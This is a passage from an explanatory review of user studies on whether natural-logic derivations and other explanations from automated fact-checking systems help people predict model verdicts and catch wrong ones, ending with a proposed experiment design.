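|---|---|---|
| No Country for Old Men | No Country for Old Men | Equivalent spans |
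| was selected | selected | Equivalent spans |
| as the best of 2007 | as the best of 2007 | Equivalent spans |
| by the grave digger | National Board of Review | Evidence span contradicts the claim span |

Most people would probably guess correctly that the model's verdict is "refuted". Without the last column, someone with only the evidence could reasonably guess "not enough information", because the National Board of Review choosing the film doesn't rule out a gravedigger choosing it too. The last phrase shows how the model treated a pair that people could read in two ways.

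### The ProoFVer experiment

Nineteen people volunteered for Krishna and colleagues' experiment, and the results cover 15. Of the four left out, one judged a set of claims that nobody else did. The other three all judged the same set, and two of them already knew natural logic.

Three participants judged each set of 24 claims. For 12 of the claims, they saw the claim, the derivation in plain phrases, and the evidence sentences quoted in the derivation. For the other 12, they saw the claim and all five sentences from the search program, without a derivation. Across all sets, participants made 360 judgements on 60 claims. None of the participants knew that a fixed rule turns the operators into a verdict.

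| ProoFVer's verdict | Right guesses with the derivation | Right guesses with evidence alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.67% | 73.33% | 18.3 |
| Refuted | 86.67% | 70% | 16.7 |
| Not enough information | 66.67% | 65% | 1.7 |
| All | 81.67% | 69.44% | 12.2 |

The percentages are consistent with 60 judgements per verdict in each condition. If so, the derivations led to 11 more correct guesses for "supported", 10 more for "refuted" and only one more for "not enough information".

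Participants agreed with each other slightly more when they had a derivation. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.71 with derivations and 0.66 without.

### Why "not enough information" was hard to guess

Krishna and colleagues think participants often unknowingly filled gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge. For example, someone who knows that Prague Castle has restaurants might guess that the model accepted the claim that the castle feeds its visitors.

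The automaton's rule may be another cause. In the Prague Castle derivation, one "unrelated" row outweighs three rows of "equivalent spans". A reader who doesn't know the rule could easily conclude that a claim with so many matches is supported. The North Vietnam derivation is even more misleading. In two rows the evidence "contradicts" the claim, so most people would guess "refuted", but ProoFVer's verdict was "not enough information".

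The published results don't list the wrong guesses people made, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed. Teaching participants the rule would separate the two causes. But anyone who knows the rule can work out every verdict without reading the spans, which is why both teams wanted participants who didn't know it. The experiment therefore measures how well the phrases suggest the rule to someone who has never learned it. A working reviewer could learn it in a few minutes and would probably do better.

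### Comparing two systems' derivations

Aly and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with six graduate and postgraduate students in computer science or linguistics, none of whom knew natural logic. The researchers reused the 20 claims from their check of operator correctness. Each claim had one derivation from QA-NatVer and one from ProoFVer, and three people judged each derivation, for a total of 120 judgements. Nobody saw both derivations for the same claim. Participants guessed the verdict from the derivation alone and rated how plausible it seemed.

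| | QA-NatVer | ProoFVer |
|---|---|---|
| Right guesses | 90% | 76.9% |
| All three readers made the same guess | 91.7% | 70% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Average plausibility, out of 5 | 4.61 | 4.16 |

With about 60 judgements per system, the 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so QA-NatVer's lead could just about be due to chance. The higher agreement among its readers makes a real difference more likely.

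Every condition in this experiment included a derivation, so the results can show that one system's derivations are easier to read than the other's, but not that either system's derivations are more useful than the evidence.

The plausibility ratings are surprisingly close. Other people had judged more than a third of ProoFVer's operators on these claims wrong, yet readers gave its derivations an average of 4.16 out of 5. One likely reason is that the readers didn't have the evidence sentences, so they couldn't check whether ProoFVer had quoted the relevant words.

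People giving ratings like these may also score an explanation highly because it makes the answer obvious. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected 902 ratings of prose explanations from crowd workers. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone was enough to work out the model's answer. Aly and colleagues warn users not to confuse explainability with correctness.

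### Who took part, and what they saw

The participants in the ProoFVer experiment were PhD students, postdocs, industry researchers and data scientists. They had no training in natural logic, but many had probably studied another kind of logic, and some would have known the three verdicts from their own work. The volunteers included James Thorne, first author of the FEVER papers, although it isn't clear whether his answers counted. Neither team recruited journalists or professional fact-checkers. The results are therefore weak evidence about readers with no technical background, who might find even the plain phrases hard to follow.

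The two conditions in the ProoFVer experiment also differed in how much evidence people had to read. Most FEVER claims need only one evidence sentence, so people without a derivation often had to read several irrelevant sentences, while people with a derivation saw only the sentences it quoted. Some of the 12-point gain may come from having less to read. A third condition with the same few sentences but no derivation would have measured how much.

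Another solution is to have each person guess twice. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses such a two-phase design to test whether people predict a model better after seeing its explanations.

The choice of claims may have made the task easier. Krishna and colleagues used only claims on which ProoFVer and two direct classifiers gave the same verdict, and Aly and colleagues used only claims on which ProoFVer and QA-NatVer agreed. Systems probably agree more often on clear-cut claims.

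The 12-point gain has a margin of error of about 9 points if all 360 judgements are treated as independent. The real margin is probably wider, because three people judged each item and usually agreed.

### A right guess about a wrong verdict

In forward prediction, readers guess the model's verdict, and a guess counts as correct if it matches, even when the model is wrong. For the claim that "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh, ProoFVer's derivation has the phrases "equivalent spans", "claim span follows from evidence span" and "equivalent spans". A reader who trusts these phrases will guess "supported". The guess counts as correct because it matches ProoFVer's verdict, even though the evidence refutes the claim.

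The reverse can happen too. In the derivation about *Psych*, the phrase "evidence span refutes claim span" appears twice, so a sensible reader would guess "refuted", which is the correct verdict on the claim. The reader would still lose a point, because ProoFVer's verdict was "supported".

A reader can also match the model without learning anything from the explanation. Hase and colleagues identify two ways to do this. The reader can judge the input independently and assume that the model got it right, or the explanation can simply give away the answer. They correct for both. For each item, they take

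effect = (1 if the guess is right with the explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if the guess is right without it, otherwise 0).

They average this separately for explanations that give away the answer and those that don't, then take the mean of the two averages. This correction can change the result completely. With one model's explanations, a language model acting as the reader guessed 93.72% of the answers correctly, but the corrected score was −15.83 points because the explanations that didn't give away the answer tended to mislead the reader.

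In the ProoFVer experiment, people could often match the model's verdict by judging the claim themselves. ProoFVer's verdicts on FEVER are right about 80% of the time, and probably more often on claims where three systems agree, so someone who judged every claim perfectly would match it at least 80% of the time without a derivation. Cases where the model is wrong are the most informative, but neither team reports separate results for them.

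Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, recommend including extra cases of this kind. They used language models as the readers and chose examples so that the model under study was wrong half the time, so a reader who always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. On several datasets, readers scored above 70% without any explanations or examples of the model's behaviour, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the model.

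The phrases also nearly reveal the verdict, since "refutes" is almost the name of one and "incomplete evidence" means roughly the same as "not enough information". When Poché and colleagues hid the category names, a dummy explanation that just named the predicted category beat every real method. A natural-logic equivalent would be a one-row derivation in which all the evidence "refutes" the whole claim. It would probably score very well in forward prediction, even though it would add nothing to a direct verdict.

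Hase and colleagues don't count it as a fault when an explanation gives away the answer, since most explanations written by people do. A derivation has to give away the verdict, because its operators determine it. But an experiment can still measure how much the rest of the derivation contributes, by blanking out the spans and showing people only the phrases. If people guessed the verdict just as well without the spans, they weren't using the part that a reviewer needs to check.

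A harder test is to have people predict the model's behaviour on a changed input, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls counterfactual simulation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes measuring whether an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to new inputs and whether those inferences are right. For example, researchers could show readers the Prague Castle derivation and ask them to predict the verdict on the same claim with "attracts" in place of "feeds". Readers could not do this just by reading the old verdict off the phrases.

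### Overlap with human rationales

Krishna and colleagues also tested, without readers, whether ProoFVer's derivations identify the right words. They used 300 FEVER claims for which they could recover a "human rationale", the phrase that an annotator removed from a Wikipedia sentence when turning it into the claim. For the gravedigger claim, this phrase is "National Board of Review".

They compared each rationale with the evidence words in ProoFVer's derivation, leaving out pairs labelled as equivalent and any words that also appear in the claim. The score combines precision (the share of the selected words that are in the rationale) and recall (the share of the rationale that the system selected):

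F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the claim that Southampton F.C. "is a soccer team", the rationale is "football club" and ProoFVer's remaining words are "professional association football club". Precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F is 0.67.

ProoFVer averaged 93.28 on a scale of 0 to 100. The two direct classifiers, judged by the words they weighted most, scored 87.61 and 86.42. Krishna and colleagues favored the classifiers in one way, by choosing the number of words for each claim that gave them the highest score. But ProoFVer had learned from derivations built partly with the same kind of annotation log, which trained it to find the altered phrase. The test also used only rationales that form a continuous phrase, which suits a system that selects spans.

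A high score means that the derivation points readers to the part of the evidence that the annotator changed. This helps a reviewer, but the operator on that pair can still be wrong. The measure also doesn't detect that ProoFVer labels some identical spans as independent, because it ignores evidence words that appear in the claim.

### Newer derivations

The most recent published reader study of natural-logic derivations appears to be the one by Aly and colleagues in 2023. Strong and colleagues tested Zero-NatVer only for accuracy. Aly and Vlachos did not study how TabVer's derivations could assist human decisions, leaving that to future work.

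The earlier results may not carry over to these systems. Zero-NatVer can pair three words of a claim with fragments of several sentences, and TabVer's derivations include entries like "COMP 5", which readers would not understand without an explanation.

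## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong verdicts?

Reviewers need to accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones. Forward prediction doesn't measure whether they can, since readers get credit for matching a verdict even when it is wrong. Reviewers need explanations with what Sun calls "utility", meaning that they help people reach a goal such as making more accurate decisions.

Nobody appears to have tested whether natural-logic proofs help people catch wrong verdicts. Experiments so far have used explanations in prose, and their results conflict. In one, explanations made little difference to how often people accepted an AI system's wrong verdicts, an error researchers call over-reliance. In another, people with explanations missed far more errors. The most likely reason for the difference is that only the first experiment let people read the evidence as well.

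### Explanations next to the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to review a mid-sized language model's true-or-false verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each verdict, participants chose either to use it or to do more research. They could see the model's certainty and open two evidence documents.

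One group also had an explanation of the verdict, another had an explanation of the model's level of certainty, and the third had only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
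| Appropriate decisions | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The third row counts a decision as appropriate if the participant used a right verdict or declined a wrong one. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often participants used the verdicts. But each group made only about 280 decisions on wrong verdicts, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is at least 8 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit or harm from the explanations. Choosing to do more research is also only weak evidence that a participant noticed an error, because participants chose it for more than a quarter of the right verdicts.

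People reported using the evidence for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. The explanation came close only in the uncertainty group, where people reported using it for 59.5% of decisions and the evidence for 64.8%. People with either kind of explanation opened fewer documents, so the explanations probably replaced some of their reading.

The certainty score had a clearer effect. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. QA-NatVer and Zero-NatVer compute a score for every operator, but their derivations don't show these scores.

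The uncertainty explanations come closest to a derivation in these experiments. To produce them, a program paired spans from the claim and the evidence, and a language model described whether each pair agreed, disagreed or was unrelated. But the result was a few paragraphs of prose, with no operators and no fixed rule leading to the verdict.

One of these explanations has a flaw that could also occur in a derivation. The claim is that a windmill could turn until it fell apart without producing as much energy as went into building it. The explanation quotes an evidence sentence that begins "No, a professor didn't say" as contradicting the claim, then quotes a few words from the middle of the same sentence as agreeing with the claim. Both quotations are accurate, but the second leaves out the opening words, which reverse the meaning. One participant in this group called some of the explanations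 "very contradictory and confused".

### Explanations in place of the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people in the United States check answers that an AI system had taken from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. The third saw an explanation written by a language model and couldn't open the article.

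| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The estimates are calculated from the two rows above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They are consistent with what Irons and colleagues found directly, that the explanation group was significantly worse at judging wrong answers. Overall accuracy hardly shows the problem, because someone who accepts nearly every answer will be right about most of them.

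Participants in the explanation group were as confident as the others. They also trusted the system that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the paragraph group. But they didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. A derivation could likewise make people trust a verdict even if they don't particularly trust derivations.

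The three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, such as the location of a study, but on lists and summaries the explanation group was significantly less accurate than the group with the full article. Most FEVER claims need only one piece of evidence, so an experiment that used only those claims might miss this kind of harm.

The study's design put the explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A natural-logic system isn't given a verdict to defend, though a verdict it has already reached internally may influence which logical operators it assigns in the proof.

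These results suggest that showing a derivation without the full evidence would be risky. Unlike the explanations in this experiment, a derivation has the advantage of quoting the source, but its quotations are much shorter than a paragraph, and the system that produced the verdict also chose them. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that access to the evidence was what mattered.

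### A score that accepting everything can't raise

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of error verifiability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader judge whether an answer is correct. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a reader who accepts all of them is right 90% of the time but never catches an error. The measure gives this reader a score of only 0.5.

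Let G be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let c₀ be 1 if a reader judges the answer correctly without the explanation, and c₁ be 1 if a reader judges it correctly with the explanation. Each is 0 otherwise. The values of G and c₀ divide the answers into four groups, and v(G, c₀) is the average of c₁ within a group. The balanced score is

v_bal = ¼ [v(0, 0) + v(0, 1) + v(1, 0) + v(1, 1)].

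For example, v(0, 0) covers wrong answers that readers accept without an explanation. It is high if the explanation exposes the error. The last term, v(1, 1), covers right answers that readers accept without an explanation, and it falls if the explanation leads them to reject these answers.

The experiment with the news articles didn't record c₀, so we can't calculate v_bal from its results. But averaging the last two rows of its table also gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The averages are about 82% for the article, 82% for the paragraphs and 69% for the explanations. This puts the explanation group 13 points behind the article group instead of 5.

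Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on competition-level mathematics problems. The students' accuracy in judging answers was 0.836 without the model's working and 0.809 with it. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the gap is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance. When language models acted as readers, seeing the working raised their accuracy from 0.550 to 0.848 if they couldn't reason first, but only from 0.850 to 0.908 if they could.

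An explanation probably helps most when readers can't easily settle the question themselves. If the evidence for a claim is one plain sentence, a derivation adds little. It might help more when the evidence is long or technical. Mathematics is an unusual test because a reader can check a solution without any outside source, whereas checking a derivation requires comparing it with the evidence.

Zhu and colleagues then compared seven models on five sets of mathematics and factual questions, again using language models as readers. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest v_bal, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. Training on people's preferences may be one cause. On one set of problems, this training lowered a model's v(0, 0) from 0.717 to 0.602, perhaps because its wrong answers became more fluent.

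It is unclear whether this trend would apply to derivations. A system that can only copy spans and choose from a fixed list of operators has less room to write persuasively. But a better model might make subtler mistakes, such as confusing two operators where a weaker model would pair unrelated phrases.

### Separate steps, or steps with warnings

Breaking an explanation into steps doesn't necessarily make its errors easier to find. When Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, v_bal rose in some cases and fell in others, with changes ranging from −0.047 to +0.037. The readers were language models, and people may respond differently. Zhu and colleagues cite another experiment from 2026 in which a more readable format helped people detect errors.

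New information was more useful. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each statement in the explanation, and a rewritten version flagged the doubtful ones. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 for all three models tested. For mathematics, pointing out where the explanation disagreed with the same model's other attempts at the problem produced a similar gain.

A natural-logic system could give similar warnings, some without a second model. For example, ProoFVer gave the independence operator to 13% of pairs with identical spans, and a few lines of code could flag every one. To catch less obvious errors, a second model could choose an operator for each pair independently, and the interface could mark any disagreement. A reviewer with several pairs to check would then know where to start, but might skip the unmarked pairs, some of which would also be wrong.

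### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Most of these participants were crowdworkers or students, and professionals may have different needs. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in mid-2024 for *Show Me the Work*. Nearly all wanted explanations that other people could verify and replicate. They wanted an automated tool to point to the part of a document, image or recording that led to its verdict, so they could check it themselves.

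One fact-checker in Poland described a practice close to a derivation. Each of their articles begins with a summary whose numbered arguments must lead to the verdict. If they don't, the team stops to work on the article more.

Derivations meet only some of the other requirements. The interviewees wanted to know which search terms a tool had used, which sources it had checked and why those sources were credible. A derivation starts after the search, so it contains none of this. The interviewees also preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official data, to articles that interpret them, but the natural-logic systems trained on FEVER learned from Wikipedia.

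When the evidence is inconclusive, fact-checkers want to know what is missing so that they can ask an expert. A derivation can show them. In the Prague Castle example, the pair "feeds" and "attracting" shows that the evidence covers the number of visitors but not whether the castle feeds them. A confidence percentage would be less helpful, and one interviewee asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?"

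The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation must be faithful to how the tool works. Some would accept one that was easy to show to readers, even if the tool didn't work that way. One worried about a tool "hallucinating the methodology". The same interviewee wasn't reassured by one tool's 20-page paper on deep learning, which they thought no journalist would understand. Journalists might not understand names like "reverse entailment" either.

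Explanations may also help professionals less than they help laypeople. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which prose explanations made laypeople better at identifying false information but did not improve journalists' performance.

More detail can also burden reviewers. In *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), 53 people reviewed articles by an AI system that linked each sentence to its sources, calculations and notes. Of these reviewers, 66% found the links helpful and 25% found them distracting, partly because some were dense and complex. These are opinions, so they don't show whether the links helped anyone catch more errors.

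### How a derivation could help or mislead

Quoted spans are probably the most useful part of a derivation, especially if the interface highlights them within the full evidence. The reviewer could then go straight to the relevant words and read the sentences around them. Highlighted spans would be similar to the retrieved paragraphs in the news-article experiment, which made people faster without measurably reducing their accuracy. They would also prevent the problem with the windmill quotation, as long as people read the whole sentence.

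The biggest danger is that a wrong derivation can look rigorous. Kekatos and colleagues warn that a system can produce a "confidently wrong certificate" if it mistranslates a sentence and then proves the wrong formula. They argue that this is worse than no certificate, because it can survive scrutiny that a bare verdict would not. Their argument is about theorem provers, and they didn't test it on readers. But a natural-logic system can also apply a sound rule to a wrong operator, and a reviewer who is told that the verdict follows by a fixed rule may not check the rule's inputs closely.

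ProoFVer's three published errors show that the labels can make a wrong verdict easier or harder for reviewers to catch. In the derivations about *Psych* and North Vietnam, the phrases suggest "refuted", which conflicts with ProoFVer's verdict. That would probably make a reviewer who doesn't know the automaton suspicious, but one who has learned the rule that two negations cancel out might be more likely to accept the wrong verdict about *Psych*. The derivation about "Hot Right Now" has no such conflict, so the reviewer has to notice that the label on the middle pair is wrong, and the label itself might discourage them from rechecking the pair.

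However, a clash isn't a reliable warning. The correct proof that Spock is not very illogical also has two negations and ends in "supported", so an untrained reviewer might reject it. We can't tell from three examples chosen to illustrate errors whether clashes more often help reviewers catch wrong verdicts or lead them to reject correct ones.

A derivation can also distract reviewers from evidence it leaves out. Suppose a search returns five sentences, and the derivation quotes one that supports the claim but omits another that contradicts it. A reviewer who checks only the quoted pairs would miss the contradiction. This is a realistic concern because the crowdworkers with explanations opened fewer documents.

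### The missing experiment

The basic experiment would show everyone the claim, the verdict and the full evidence, and give only some people the derivation as well. Because everyone would have the full evidence, the derivation couldn't help just by giving people less to read. Two more groups would help show which part of the derivation matters.

| Group | What people see besides the evidence | What the group tests |
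|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Nothing | How many errors people catch unaided |
| Pairs | The aligned spans, without labels | Whether pointing to the relevant words helps |
| Derivation | The spans, with operators in plain phrases | Whether the operators add anything |
| Flagged derivation | The same, with doubtful pairs marked | Whether an outside check helps |

The main outcome should be the share of wrong verdicts that people reject. Researchers should also measure the share of right verdicts that people reject, since a derivation that made people suspicious of everything would help them catch many errors but waste a lot of time. They should record how long each decision takes. They should also ask people to mark the step they think is wrong, so that a reviewer who rejects a verdict for a bad reason doesn't get the same credit as one who finds the mistake. The evidence-only group could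 supply c₀ for calculating v_bal.

The wrong verdicts should be real errors by a natural-logic system, and they should include several kinds:

- a wrong operator on a well-chosen pair
- a span that leaves out an important word
- operators that look right one by one but lead to the wrong verdict
- a derivation that ignores a relevant sentence

The set should also contain correct verdicts whose proofs have a wrong step, because a reviewer who finds that step might reject the verdict. It should include all three verdicts. The crowdworker experiment had only "true" and "false", which left out "not enough information", the verdict that a single wrong independence operator produces. Unlike the sets in both forward-prediction studies, it shouldn't be limited to claims on which several systems agree.

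In the crowdworker experiment, half of the verdicts were wrong, and in the news-article experiment, 30% of the answers were. A good system would make fewer mistakes, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare. One version of the experiment should therefore use a realistic error rate, such as one in ten, even though this would require many more decisions.

The crowdworkers without explanations declined about 65% of the wrong verdicts. An experiment would need about 330 decisions on wrong verdicts in each group, or roughly 42 people judging eight wrong verdicts each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 75%. The real number would be higher because this calculation assumes independent decisions, and decisions by the same person or about the same claim are not independent. For the same reason, the experiment should use dozens of claims.

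If the full derivation helped reviewers no more than the unlabelled pairs did, they would not need to see its operators, even though the operators determine the verdict. If people with derivations accepted more of both correct and wrong verdicts, the appearance of rigour would be a likely cause. Teaching the automaton's rule to half of the people in the derivation groups would show whether training helps them find errors or only makes them more willing to accept a double negation.

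According to Kekatos and colleagues, how practitioners and readers interpret such guarantees is one of the field's open problems. Crowdworkers could provide most of the data, but the experiment should also include professional fact-checkers, who are much harder to recruit. For their 2024 interviews, Warren and colleagues advertised on professional mailing lists, on social media and at an international conference. They received 31 genuine responses and more than 200 spurious ones, and ended up with ten participants.
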